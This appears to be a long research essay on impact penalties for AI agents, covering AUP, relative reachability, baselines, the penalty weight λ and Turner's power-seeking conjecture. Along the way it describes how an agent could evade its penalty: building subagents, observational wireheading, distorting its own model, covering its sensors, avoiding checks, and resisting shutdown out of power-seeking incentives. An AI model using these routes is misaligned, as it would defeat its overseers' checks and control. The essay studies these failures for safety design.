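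AUP's penalty can favour spilling the coffee over driving safely, and crashing over both. Suppose the car will crash if the agent does nothing, and the agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals is worth 10 if the drive goes well, 9 if the coffee spills and 0 after a crash. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses relative to doing nothing, so before scaling, the penalty is 10 for steering safely, 9 for steering and spilling the coffee, and 0 for crashing. A large enough task reward would still keep the car on the road.

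Going back to the inaction baseline doesn't always help. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver, so doing nothing from the start also ends in a crash.

A better default, such as following the road, could fix this, but Krakovna and colleagues say such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a safe default policy, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. They call finding safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties there.

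Another candidate baseline is an agent that always delegates to a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's proposal to use such an agent as a standard for judging performance. As a baseline for impact, it would avoid the crash if somebody were ready to take the wheel at every moment.

Another weakness is that somebody could choose the default "do nothing" action to make an agent's action look harmless. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses this for software agents. It puts a price on actions that affect things such as financial ledgers, databases and security permissions, and a contract fixes the default in advance so the operator can't pick a more flattering one after seeing the price. Whoever writes the contract still has to find a default that is safe in every situation it covers.

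### Damage that arrives later

The simplest stepwise comparison also misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later the vase is still whole, as it would be if the agent had held on to it. By the time the vase nears the ground, the agent can do nothing to save it, so the baseline also includes the broken vase and the agent receives no penalty for breaking it.

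The remedy is an inaction rollout, the forward simulation that Turner and colleagues use for the off-switch. The agent is penalized at the moment it lets go of the vase, because the vase breaks in the simulation where the agent drops it and then does nothing, but not in the simulation where the agent does nothing throughout.

The designer has to decide how far ahead to look. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later moment, which is easy to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all future steps and give later steps less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a vase that breaks after two steps counts for 81% of the full damage, but one that breaks after fifty steps counts for only about 0.5%. With a factor of 0.99, the break after fifty steps counts for about 61%. The sum includes harm at any delay,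 but long-delayed harm adds little to the penalty unless the factor is close to 1.

Even with a perfect model of the environment, a rollout can give the wrong impact for an action that is only the first part of a plan. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump. The agent can simulate taking off, but it does nothing for the rest of the rollout, so it can't prepare to land. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead. That would measure the jump's impact correctly, but it would remove a safeguard. Inaction rollouts heavily penalize the agent for starting a plan that is harmless only if completed, which matters because people may need to switch the agent off halfway through.

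### Open doors and red lights

Rollouts penalize the agent for a predicted harm, but under the stepwise baseline the agent then has no reason to prevent that harm. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Wind from outside could knock over a vase, and the agent receives a penalty for this when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door.

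*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a LessWrong post by Krakovna, describes a more serious case. An agent has to drive along a straight road, and once it has accelerated, the car keeps moving at a constant speed by default. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. The agent is penalized for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates, because the rollout predicts the collision. When it reaches the light, doing nothing would also hit the pedestrian, so driving on adds no further penalty. Braking would probably add one, since it departs from the default.

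Stopping at the light is a form of offsetting, because it undoes the acceleration. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back on the belt, and with it the incentive to brake. The agent's predicted behaviour in these cases depends on the baseline as follows:

| Case | Starting state | Never having acted | Doing nothing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on its way to a customer | Takes it away | Leaves it | Leaves it |
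| Vase rescued from a belt | Keeps it safe | Puts it back | Keeps it safe |
| Front door on the way out | Closes it | Closes it | Leaves it open |
| Pedestrian at a red light | Stops | Stops | Drives on |

A reader of the post asked whether the baseline should carry a value, so that the agent would depart from a bad default and preserve a good one. Vika replied that the baseline is meant to show what happens by default, so that the agent isn't penalized for effects it didn't cause. Specifying what *should* happen usually requires human input about each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. The same reader suggested comparing both options with the current state, in which the pedestrian is alive. Turner answered that this would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid being shut down. The agent is running now and could stay on, so allowing a shutdown would count as a very large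 change.

Vika proposes returning to the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. If the agent receives reward for as long as the vase is intact, rather than only once for moving it, it no longer gains by breaking the vase afterwards. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping things as they are. Many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task has a reason to resist being switched off.

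If the task reward can't change, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. After the agent rescues the vase, the baseline becomes a world where the vase is safely off the belt. Until the agent reaches the shop, the baseline is still a house with its door closed. This handles both cases, but only if rewards are rare. If the agent earned a reward at every step, the baseline would restart at every step, making it the same as the stepwise baseline.

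Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a map of what causes what, to distinguish the two kinds of offsetting. The agent would leave alone whatever follows from reaching its goal, such as the vase being safe, and would be free to undo everything else. Someone has to supply the graph, and the method doesn't yet extend to tasks without a goal state. They conclude that the problem of offsetting is still unsolved.

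### Giving the ability to another system

A better baseline doesn't help if the agent can put new abilities somewhere the penalty doesn't measure. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and the future-tasks method both protect the agent's own options. Armstrong argued in 2020 that an agent could get round such a measure by building a second system, called a subagent. If the agent would be penalized for gaining an ability, it can build a subagent that has the ability instead. The penalty doesn't increase, because the agent's own ability hasn't changed.

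Naiff and Goel give two conditions for this to work. The agent must not control the machine once the machine starts acting, because otherwise the machine's actions would count as the agent's own. Building the machine must also not incur a large penalty. They report that these conditions are loose.

The argument applies to penalties on gains in ability, including the part of AUP meant to stop the agent from acquiring power. It doesn't directly apply to penalties on losses, such as relative reachability, because a subagent's new abilities don't cancel the penalty on the agent for losing its own. It also applies less to measures that describe the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of billions of variables, because a change in the air pressure in Dhaka counts regardless of who built the machine that caused it.

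That last protection depends on the baseline, however. Under the stepwise baseline, a machine that is already running keeps working whether or not the agent acts, so its effects appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. The agent can incur a penalty only for building the machine, and only for effects that the rollout predicts. Naiff and Goel note that the agent could instead persuade a human to act for it.

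An agent can also lower its total penalty by restricting itself. In a comment on Vika's post, Armstrong called the stepwise penalty time-inconsistent, meaning that the agent would accept a penalty now to limit what it can do later. Suppose a robot's only auxiliary goal is to reach a cupboard, and it must walk past the cupboard to get to work. It starts ten steps away, passes within one step and finishes ten steps away on the other side. With a discount factor of 0.9, its ability to reach the cupboard rises from 0.35 to 0.9 and falls back again, so the penalties total about 1.1. If it first locked the cupboard and destroyed the key, it would incur a single penalty of 0.35 and none afterwards.

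One repair is to use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal, so that the agent is penalized for becoming better at its task. But an agent could still arrange for a subagent to hold it back just enough to make building and pausing look equally good at every step, and the measured difference would again be zero. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) relies less on the impact penalty. It ranks five goals in strict order: deference to humans, keeping the off-switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact as measured by a version of AUP, and the task. Its proofs extend to agents that create copies of themselves, but only under the assumptions of the formal model.

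### Lowering λ until the agent is useful

Even with a sound measure and baseline, the designer has to choose λ. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering it until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. The safety of this approach depends on whether a harmless plan becomes attractive to the agent before a harmful one does.

Suppose a robot can do nothing, follow a sensible plan that earns 6 with an impact of 2, or follow a disastrous plan that has an impact of 20 but earns 9 because of a flaw in the reward. The sensible plan scores 6 − 2λ, which is negative when λ is above 3, so the robot does nothing. The disastrous plan scores 9 − 20λ and becomes the best choice only when λ falls below 1/6. Between those values, the robot follows the sensible plan, as the designer wants. A designer who starts with λ at 10 and keeps halving it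 will stop at 2.5, when the robot first does useful work.

Now suppose the measure gives the disaster an impact of only 5. The useful range of λ shrinks to between 1 and 3. A designer who starts at 9.5 and lowers λ by 3 each time goes from 3.5 to 0.5 and skips the range, which is the danger Lindner and colleagues describe. Halving λ each time would work, because it can't skip a range whose top is more than twice its bottom. But if the measured impact of the disaster is 3, the range disappears. The robot then goes straight from doing nothing to the disastrous plan when λ drops below 3, no matter how small the steps are.

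In this example, the bottom of the range is the extra reward from the disaster divided by its extra impact. The top is the reward from the sensible plan divided by its impact. A cap on the task reward limits the disaster's extra reward, so the designer mainly needs a measure that scores every disaster far above the sensible plan. The starting λ also has to be high enough, or the agent might choose a disaster at that value.

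Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where no penalty weight λ makes the agent behave well. The agent earns reward for production and loses λ points for each tonne of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions both earn 10, but one releases 2 tonnes of toxic waste and the other releases 5 tonnes of oxygen. The toxic reaction scores higher at any positive λ because the penalty depends only on mass. Raising λ doesn't make the agent switch to the harmless reaction, since it runs the toxic one until λ exceeds 5 and then shuts the plant down.

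Lindner and colleagues expect a similar problem in chaotic environments, where even ordinary movement changes what happens later. If the penalty weight λ is high, the agent hardly moves. If λ is low enough to allow movement, it may be too low to prevent real damage. The problem is worse for an agent that predicts consequences more accurately, because it foresees more of the differences its movements make. They suggest comparing probabilities averaged over outside disturbances instead of comparing two exact futures. This builds on Armstrong and Levinstein's approach, but in 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no working implementation.

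People also have to notice when λ has become too low. Naiff and Goel doubt that they can do this reliably, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that its overseers don't. A robot could do its job well for months before anybody discovered the damage. The gridworld experiments avoided this difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure that was hidden from the agent and reflected whether it had behaved safely. A designer who had such a measure for the real world could use it as the reward and wouldn't need an impact penalty.

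Lindner and colleagues propose treating a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback, instead of letting λ determine the outcome. This would help with harms that the measure detects and the designer can judge. Overman and Bayati replace the fixed λ with one that adjusts automatically during use. Other proposals abandon the trade-off. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* proposes first ruling out plans that would harm the people being protected, then letting the agent pursue its task among the remaining plans. Nayebi similarly ranks low impact above the task, so that no amount of task reward can justify extra impact. But a strict ranking brings back the omelette problem, because the agent will never cook unless the measure treats broken eggs as no impact at all.

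## Whether the state of an open-ended world can be defined and observed

In the examples so far, somebody could list the possible states and the agent could observe them. Osogami argues that neither will be true in the open world. How much harm an action does depends on the state in which the agent takes it. Deleting a file, for example, is serious only if there is no backup. An agent could in principle work out later states from the record of its actions if it knew the starting state and the probable results of every action, but nobody can fully observe the starting state of a city or the internet. Osogami therefore proposes rules about actions instead of states, because an agent can always observe its own actions.

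Osogami makes this argument in a position paper, without an experiment to support it. Osogami claims only that impact measures aren't enough, and grants that they could help to reduce existential risk. In a footnote, Osogami adds that there has been little research on impact measures under partial observability, and cites a single work. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a partially observable MDP, but there the agent is uncertain about its true objective rather than the state of the world.

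Osogami calls states "hard to define or observe", and these are separate problems. The rules of poker define every possible deal, but players can't see each other's cards. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes the opposite case, in which an agent sees the scratch it has made on a wall but doesn't know that the scratch is undesirable. A better camera wouldn't solve this problem, though it would help a robot that couldn't see the wall.

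### Choosing which changes count

If an impact measure counts every physical change, so that the designer doesn't have to choose which changes matter, every action may get the largest possible impact, because every action rearranges particles. A penalty that is the same for all actions can't help the agent choose between them. Suppose a careful plan earns 6, a disastrous one earns 9, and both have an impact of 1. With a penalty weight of λ, they score 6 − λ and 9 − λ, so the agent prefers the disastrous plan until λ exceeds 9, and then it does nothing.

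This failure could also appear late, because an agent that predicts more accurately foresees more of its own effects. A designer might test an agent whose crude model of a room clearly distinguishes walking past a vase from breaking it. The tests would not reveal that this distinction could vanish once the agent learned to predict the air currents from each step.

So somebody has to choose which features matter. Counting only large objects doesn't solve the problem, because, as Naiff and Goel show, a slight shift in the planets' orbits would then count as a larger impact than the death of every human. They conclude that a measure has to draw on what humans care about. They expect learning this to be easier than learning human values in full, though it seems to bring back the list of harms that impact measures were supposed to replace.

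One of their reasons is that people agree more about how big a change is than about whether it is good. Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Where people disagree about the size of a change, the designer can use the highest estimate, which is more cautious but makes the agent less useful. The features can also be rough, because a change in something nobody values may reveal a change in something people do value. Few people care about the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would affect many other things.

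Naiff and Goel offer no data on how much people agree, and their examples are very large events. People may agree less about the actions of an office agent. One person may think that deleting an old log file changes nothing, while another knows that an investigation depends on the file.

### Concepts that change as the agent learns

Even well-chosen features depend on a particular way of describing the world, and an agent that learns will revise its description. Naiff and Goel point out that people do this too. For example, someone who loses their religious faith stops thinking of private blasphemy as a grave act. They worry that an agent's idea of low impact could drift away from the human idea in the same way, even if nobody changes the penalty.

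A reader's comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, a 2019 post by Turner, uses land ownership as an example of a concept that people had to revise when the world changed. Ownership once extended upwards without limit, and nobody needed to set a limit until aeroplanes existed. An agent penalised for entering other people's land, in the old sense, would have counted a single flight as thousands of trespasses. To revise the concept sensibly, the agent would have to know why people cared about trespassing.

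Naiff and Goel suggest that developers first train a model to predict the world well, and only then teach it the concept of impact from human ratings, perhaps using a separate classifier so that the ratings don't alter the model's predictions. This would keep the concept stable during training, but it could stop fitting the agent's model of the world if the agent kept learning after deployment. Naiff and Goel also warn that the agent might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

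### Measuring abilities instead of the world

Turner responds to these difficulties by holding that people find an event impactful when it changes their ability to get what they want, so impact isn't mainly about the state of the world. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change the state enormously, but it wouldn't matter to anyone.

Turner had already built a measure on this idea. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post that introduced AUP, defines auxiliary goals over the agent's history of actions and observations instead of over states. The agent still compares acting with doing nothing, using a model that predicts what it will observe. Nobody has to specify how far apart two states are. Another advantage Turner lists is that the result shouldn't depend on how the agent divides the world into objects.

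Suppose an office robot's only auxiliary goal is to receive bright camera images. If it shuts itself in a dark cupboard, it loses the ability to achieve this goal and incurs a penalty. If it gains control of every light in the building, it may become better at achieving the goal, which also incurs a penalty. Both penalties can be calculated without a floor plan. But if the robot breaks a vase, its ability to receive bright images stays the same, so the penalty is zero.

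Turner expects a wide range of goals to do better, because gains in power help with nearly all of them. Such a range would detect an agent that took over the building, but might not detect one that broke the vase. For agents in the near future, Turner accepts that the goals should relate to what the agent ought to be careful about. On a factory floor, these might be goals connected with cleaning and stacking pallets. The designer therefore still has to choose features, but the choice can be less specific than a list of harms. For example, a goal about stacking pallets gives the robot a reason not to block the aisles, even if the designer never mentioned them.

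Replacing states with observations also gives the agent a new way to evade the impact measure, which the 2018 post calls observational wireheading. The agent builds a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and displays the observations that goal rewards. The agent's measured ability to achieve the auxiliary goals then stays the same while it pursues its main task without restraint. Turner proposes penalizing any action that doesn't make the main task easier to achieve, since building such a device would normally be a detour from that task. Turner thinks this may be too strict.

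Another reader of the 2019 post objected that goals refer to things in somebody's model of the world, and those things may not exist. A person who believes in ghosts may want the ghosts to be happy. An AI that tried to preserve this person's expected success could do so by making them believe that the ghosts were happy. Turner agreed and added a worse case, in which a driver is about to realize that the car is heading for a cliff. Realizing this would lower the driver's estimate of what they can still achieve, so the AI has a reason to distract them. Turner conceded that the formal definitions weren't good enough to serve as an AI's objective, and said that AUP tries to avoid the difficulty by penalizing the AI for disempowering people in catastrophic ways.

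A third reader argued that measuring impact on people's abilities would require a detailed understanding of human values and concepts. The replies were that a slightly wrong set of auxiliary goals should do far less damage than a slightly wrong main goal, and that the most promising version wouldn't need to learn human values at all. The first reply is plausible, since the auxiliary goals restrain the agent rather than direct it.

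Better-known versions of AUP went back to modeling the environment as an MDP, and Overman and Bayati still introduce the method that way in 2026. In an MDP the agent observes the state itself, so a measure based on observations is equivalent to one based on states. Experiments in fully visible gridworlds therefore can't show whether Turner's original version would work when most of the world is hidden.

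### What the agent can't see

In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri reviewed relative reachability, AUP and the future-tasks method, and concluded that none was ready to be used outside gridworlds. They ran no experiments and said they expected to be partly wrong.

Their most basic objection is to relative reachability. It averages over every state in the environment, so computing it requires a list of all the states, and the agent has to know which one it is in. They also object to the forward simulations that all three methods use to catch delayed effects. A real agent measures its surroundings imprecisely, and in a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny errors soon spoil the forecast. If an error doubles at every step, it is about a thousand times as large after ten steps and about a trillion times as large after forty.

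This problem is worst for the future-tasks method, because its baseline is a world in which the agent has never acted. By the fortieth step, the agent has to simulate forty steps of that world, with no observations of it to correct the simulation. AUP and stepwise relative reachability start each simulation from the present, so the agent can use its latest observations.

Chaos may do less harm to a measure of abilities than to a measure of exact states. Nobody can forecast next month's weather in detail, but an agent can be fairly sure that it will still be able to buy milk. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) makes a related point about decisions in general, which is that an agent can be unsure of the physical state without losing anything. In one case in the paper, the agent can't distinguish two hidden states, which have probabilities p₁ and p₂. An agent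 that saw the state could act at no cost, and for one that doesn't see it, the lowest possible expected cost is

min(p₁Δ₁, p₂Δ₂)

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ can be read as the costs of choosing wrongly in each state. Suppose a robot has to cut a cable or leave it, and there is a 1% chance that the cable is live. Cutting a live cable costs 1,000, and leaving a dead one uncut costs 2. The expected cost is 10 if the robot cuts and 1.98 if it doesn't, so it should leave the cable alone. If the robot could do its job by another route, its ignorance about the cable would cost nothing.

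Osogami's argument is therefore too broad if it means that an agent must always know the full state. The agent needs more information only when situations that look the same to it require different actions. But the robot could decide about the cable only because somebody had told it how much harm cutting a live one would do. It would have no estimate of the harm or probability of a catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

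Schimpf and Fluri also argue that partial observability is a problem for any method that depends on predicting consequences, not just for impact measures. Even an AI that knew human values perfectly could cause a catastrophe, because it wouldn't know all the consequences of its actions.

### When a learned estimate is enough

Schimpf and Fluri make an exception for AUP. Its usual definition assumes a fully observable MDP, but they think it should work wherever an agent can learn a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can still collect from its present situation. An agent can learn one without observing the full state. A poker player, for example, can learn from experience that a certain hand and pattern of betting usually win, without seeing the other players' cards.

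In AUP, the agent would learn one such estimate for each auxiliary goal, using its history of observations in place of the state. Some evidence supports learning these estimates in environments with too many states to list. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found that preserving value for a single randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects in large simulated worlds.

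Learning an estimate still requires feedback. Suppose an email agent has the auxiliary goal of keeping a document confidential. If a stranger reads a leaked copy and nobody reports it, the agent receives the same observations as if the document were safe, so more training can't improve its estimate. A learned value function removes the need to list the states, but only changes that eventually affect the agent's observations can affect its penalty.

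Schimpf and Fluri also note that all three methods need a warm-up period in which the agent learns to estimate what it can reach or achieve. If it learns in a simulation, its estimates may be wrong in the real world, because no simulation includes everything. If it learns in the real world, it acts without a reliable penalty until it has learned enough. This matters little for a robot that might break a vase, but a very powerful agent could make an irreversible mistake during the warm-up.

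Schimpf and Fluri therefore want a guarantee before the agent's first contact with the real world. For relative reachability and future tasks, they found only experimental evidence from a few small environments. AUP's learning process has been proven to converge under certain conditions, and there are results on choosing λ so that harmless plans become attractive before catastrophic ones. Schimpf and Fluri call the work on λ very promising, but it doesn't make the agent safe while the estimates are still wrong.

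### An agent that scores its own impact

In all of these methods, the agent predicts both what its action will do and what would happen without it. Naiff and Goel point out that this gives the agent an incentive to distort its own model of the world. If its model predicts that a damaging plan will have little effect, the agent can carry out the plan and receive almost no penalty.

They compare this with reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the signal that reports its success. They consider the incentive to distort the model stronger, because a distorted model both improves the agent's score and frees it to pursue its real goals. In 2023, they found little research on this, or on what happens to low impact when an agent revises its concepts.

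An agent's incentive to block its own sensors depends on when it calculates the penalty. Suppose a robot considers covering its camera and then walking through a row of vases. If it scores the whole plan beforehand using its current model, it predicts the broken vases, and covering the camera doesn't reduce the penalty. If it instead calculates the penalty after each action, using its beliefs at that time, it may avoid the whole penalty by covering the camera. A separate system could calculate the penalty, but it would need its own way of observing the vases.

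Naiff and Goel propose restating the existing measures for an agent that sees only observations and predicts the next ones with an imperfect model. Researchers could then build small worlds of this kind and check whether capable agents find ways around the penalty.

### A penalty on changes in belief

Nayebi addresses part of this task with a version of AUP for agents that can't see the state. It is part of a design for corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown. The setting is a one-round game in which the assistant and a human each observe some evidence about a randomly drawn hidden state. The assistant may send a message. It then acts immediately, switches itself off, or waits for the human to either approve the action or switch the assistant off.

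Let b be the assistant's belief before its move, and b′ its belief after the move and the human's reply. The designer supplies k auxiliary functions, each of which gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The penalty is the average change in their expected scores:

penalty = (1/k) × sum over i of |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Suppose one function scores 1 if the off-switch works and another scores 1 if a certain file exists. The assistant is certain that the switch works, before and after its move, but its confidence that the file exists falls from 80% to 50%. The changes are 0 and 0.3, so the penalty is their average, 0.15.

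The formula works when the agent can't observe the true state, but not when nobody can define the possible states, because it needs a set of states for the belief to cover and a rule for what each action does in each state. Its auxiliary functions score the state itself, whereas those in ordinary AUP score what the agent could achieve from that state. To protect an ability, the designer therefore has to include a function that describes it, as Nayebi's function for the off-switch does.

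Averaging over a belief can also hide a change completely. Suppose the assistant has no idea whether a server is on, and flips its power switch. It gives the server a 50% chance of being on both before and after the flip, so the expected score stays the same and the penalty is zero, although the server has certainly changed. If the assistant had first checked and found the server running, flipping the switch would have changed the score from 1 to 0. An assistant can therefore lower its penalty by not checking, which is a very simple form of the distortion that Naiff and Goel describe.

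For current language models, Nayebi suggests measuring distances between the model's internal representations instead of listing states, and reports that this works for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Agents that use tools for hours will need richer data, and extending the penalty to open-ended sets of actions is unfinished.

### What the theorem assumes

This penalty measures low impact, the fourth of Nayebi's five ranked goals, above only the task. Higher-ranked goals have larger weights in the total score. According to the main theorem for the one-round game, this assistant's best policy is always to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and incur no impact penalty, and to do its task as well as it can within those limits.

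The result depends on several conditions:

- The option to wait must be available.
- There must be a truthful message that brings the impact penalty to zero.
- The weights must be far enough apart. If task scores lie between −1 and 1 and the smallest penalty above zero is 0.01, low impact needs more than 200 times the weight of the task.

The proof assumes that the penalty can take only finitely many values, so there is a smallest one above zero. This assumption is reasonable in a small game. In an open-ended environment, beliefs can shift by any amount, so there may be no smallest nonzero penalty and no weight large enough for the proof to hold.

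Nayebi also proves that the assistant rarely fails even when its scores are learned approximations. The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average over cases. The theorem itself requires a limit on the error in every possible history. A developer can estimate an average from a sample of cases, but no sample can show that the worst error in an open-ended world is small.

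The conditions for the many-round version are harder to satisfy. For the weights alone to be enough, the discount factor γ has to be below 1/3 even in the most favourable case, and below about 0.005 if the smallest penalty above zero is 0.01. The vase example used 0.9. With γ below 1/3, the assistant would give little weight to anything more than a few steps ahead. Nayebi's alternative is to cap the rewards. The guarantee also weakens quickly, because the limit on the probability of failure includes a factor that grows with every round. With γ at 0.3, that factor is about 73,000 after ten rounds, so the learned scores would have to be extremely accurate for the limit to be useful.

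A separate result concerns the gradual loss of human control, which the model tracks on a meter from 0 to 1. Even if the assistant makes no mistakes, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of the meter nearing 1 within ten rounds is at most about 95%. The true chance may be much lower.

Corrigibility doesn't guarantee good results, either. Nayebi gives the example of an assistant that always waits for approval from a human who approves everything, and can still do harm every time. The proof that people benefit therefore assumes an overseer who switches the assistant off whenever the evidence suggests that its action would do more harm than shutting it down. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent that attackers can rewrite will ever become unsafe.

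### Changes that other people make

Nayebi defines "doing nothing" as an imaginary action that leaves the world exactly as it is, although the actual world keeps changing when an agent does nothing. Under this definition, the belief after doing nothing is the same as the belief before, so the formula compares b′ with b.

Suppose the assistant is certain that a file exists, and there is a 30% chance that a colleague will delete it during the next step. The only auxiliary function scores 1 if the file exists. If the assistant's model includes the colleague and the assistant leaves the file unlocked, the expected score falls from 1 to 0.7, and the assistant incurs a penalty of 0.3 for the colleague's behavior. If it locks the file so that the colleague can't delete it, the score stays at 1 and the penalty is zero. Under ordinary AUP's stepwise baseline, the assistant would instead incur no penalty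 for leaving the file unlocked and a penalty of 0.3 for locking it.

Under Nayebi's definition, other people's changes count as the agent's impact whenever the agent's model predicts them. This is close to the case of the sushi and the customer. In a simulated experiment in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a penalty measured from the starting state similarly led agents to destroy newly generated patterns. The problem is less extreme with Nayebi's reference because it moves forward at every step. The assistant has an incentive to stop changes before they happen, but once the colleague has deleted the file, it has no reason to restore it, since restoring it would be another change.

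The damage is limited because the assistant has to wait for approval, so it could only propose to lock the file, and the human could refuse. But the design ranks low impact above the task, so an assistant with many possible proposals would tend to favour those that keep things as they are. Also, if the colleague may delete the file whatever the assistant writes, no truthful message brings the penalty to zero, and one of the theorem's conditions fails.

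The human's reply causes a similar problem. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that a file exists, and the human's approval raises this to 90%. Nothing has happened to the file, but the expected score has risen by 0.4. The formula counts this rise as impact, which gives the assistant a reason to avoid learning from the people who oversee it.

One possible fix is to compare b′ with the belief the assistant would hold at the same later moment if it had done nothing and had received the same information. Nayebi's multi-round version already does part of this, since it includes an ordinary no-op action and measures the loss of human control against it. If the impact penalty used the same baseline, the assistant would not be penalized for the colleague's deletion. But the assistant would have to predict what its colleagues would do without it, and the comparison could be only as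 accurate as that prediction.

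## Whether a measure can work without a list of the causes of catastrophe

Even an agent that could observe everything might miss a danger that nobody had told it to look for. In much of the research on safe agents, designers mark certain states, or actions in certain states, as unsafe. Osogami argues that designers can't do this for existential risk because nobody can list its direct causes, and so nobody can choose features that would reliably show when an action is dangerous.

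Any list of the causes of catastrophe would surely be incomplete, but an impact measure could work without one if nearly every catastrophe an agent might cause shared an early, measurable sign. In the same way, a smoke alarm detects fires that start in ways its designer never imagined, because nearly all fires produce smoke. Extinction itself wouldn't be useful as the sign, because the agent would have to predict it before acting, and it can't predict the result of a cause that its model leaves out.

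### Which measures depend on a list

Osogami's argument applies most directly to Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of millions or billions of variables. Their list doesn't have to include the danger, but the comparison can work only if the danger changes something on the list and the AI's forecasts show that change. The argument also applies to the belief-based version of AUP, whose auxiliary functions score features that the designer picks.

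Relative reachability weights every state equally, so nobody has to identify the dangerous ones, but it also can't rank states by importance. Suppose a world has ten independent yes-or-no features, and the agent can reach all 1,024 possible states. Two of the features are whether each of two vases is whole, and a third is whether humanity exists. If the agent permanently destroys one vase or humanity, it can no longer reach 512 of the states, so with a discount factor of 1 the penalty is 0.5. If it permanently breaks both vases, it can no longer reach 768 states and the penalty is 0.75, which is more than the penalty for ending humanity. In a realistic description, human extinction would change far more than one feature, but somebody would have to write that description or give the states different weights.

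AUP needs no list of dangers if, as Turner expects, random auxiliary goals are enough to detect gains in power. It could then treat a gain in power as a warning sign, whatever the specific danger.

Osogami's own proposal, which regulates sequences of actions, needs a list of permitted actions instead. Designers first remove inherently dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, and keep only those that are acceptable one at a time in normal conditions. Osogami accepts that designers must enumerate every permitted action, at least implicitly, and holds that an agent whose actions are too open-ended for this isn't yet fit for deployment. That standard would probably exclude the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested, since a single shell command can do almost anything.

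### Turner's conjecture

Turner stated the idea about power in a LessWrong post, *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020). The conjecture is that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". A goal is unaligned if pursuing it as well as possible leads to behaviour people don't want, and an optimal policy is one that earns the most reward.

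Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys somebody's ability to get what they want. Some catastrophes depend on unusual values. For example, a single tied shoe is a catastrophe for an agent that values only a universe where nobody has ever tied a shoe. Turner calls an asteroid strike an objective catastrophe because it destroys almost every agent's ability to get what it wants, whatever that is. Turner thinks most human catastrophes are objective. Human values are complicated, but people who still have energy, resources and time can usually build something they value, even after a serious loss.

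The conjecture further assumes that humanity's long-term prospects stay reasonably good as long as people keep control of the future. It also assumes that an agent would realistically have a reason to take that control only to gain power for its own goal, a claim of which Turner is "fairly sure". Turner illustrates the conflict with two agents, Ogre and Giant, each of which earns reward for its own power. They have identical reward functions but still compete, because Ogre could do more with Giant's resources. An agent pursuing some other goal would usually need resources too, so it could harm people without wanting to.

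If the conjecture is true, designers could penalize an agent for gaining power, and wouldn't need to foresee how it might cause a catastrophe or tell it what people value. In Turner's example, an ideal version of AUP would discourage an agent that makes paperclips from building lots of factories or copying itself, but the agent could still make narrow improvements to its production process.

AUP depends on the stronger of two readings of the conjecture, which Joe Collman distinguished in a comment on the post. He compared the weaker reading to the statement that people teleported to the moon tend to die because they have no oxygen. This is true, but giving them oxygen wouldn't save them. In the same way, most catastrophes could come from power-seeking, and an agent that didn't seek power could still cause one. The stronger reading, which Turner had given elsewhere, is that unless the goal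 is evil, a catastrophic optimal policy is catastrophic because of power-seeking.

A penalty on gaining power could fail even if only a few catastrophic plans don't involve gaining power, because the agent doesn't choose its plan at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has 1,000 possible plans, of which ten are catastrophic and nine of those ten involve gaining power. A perfect penalty on power removes the nine. An agent that picked at random from the remaining 991 would choose the last catastrophic plan about 0.1% of the time. But the agent picks the plan that scores highest, so if the catastrophic plan scores highest, the agent will choose it every time. The penalty therefore works only if such exceptions are rare and also score lower than the best safe plan.

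### The evidence about power

The best-known support is a theorem by Turner and others. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) summarizes it as a proof that, in a wide class of environments, optimal policies for random reward functions tend to move to states with high power. Suppose, for example, that an agent can let people shut it down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes gets a random reward from the same distribution, the best outcome is among the nine 90% of the time, so an agent with a random goal usually does better by staying on.

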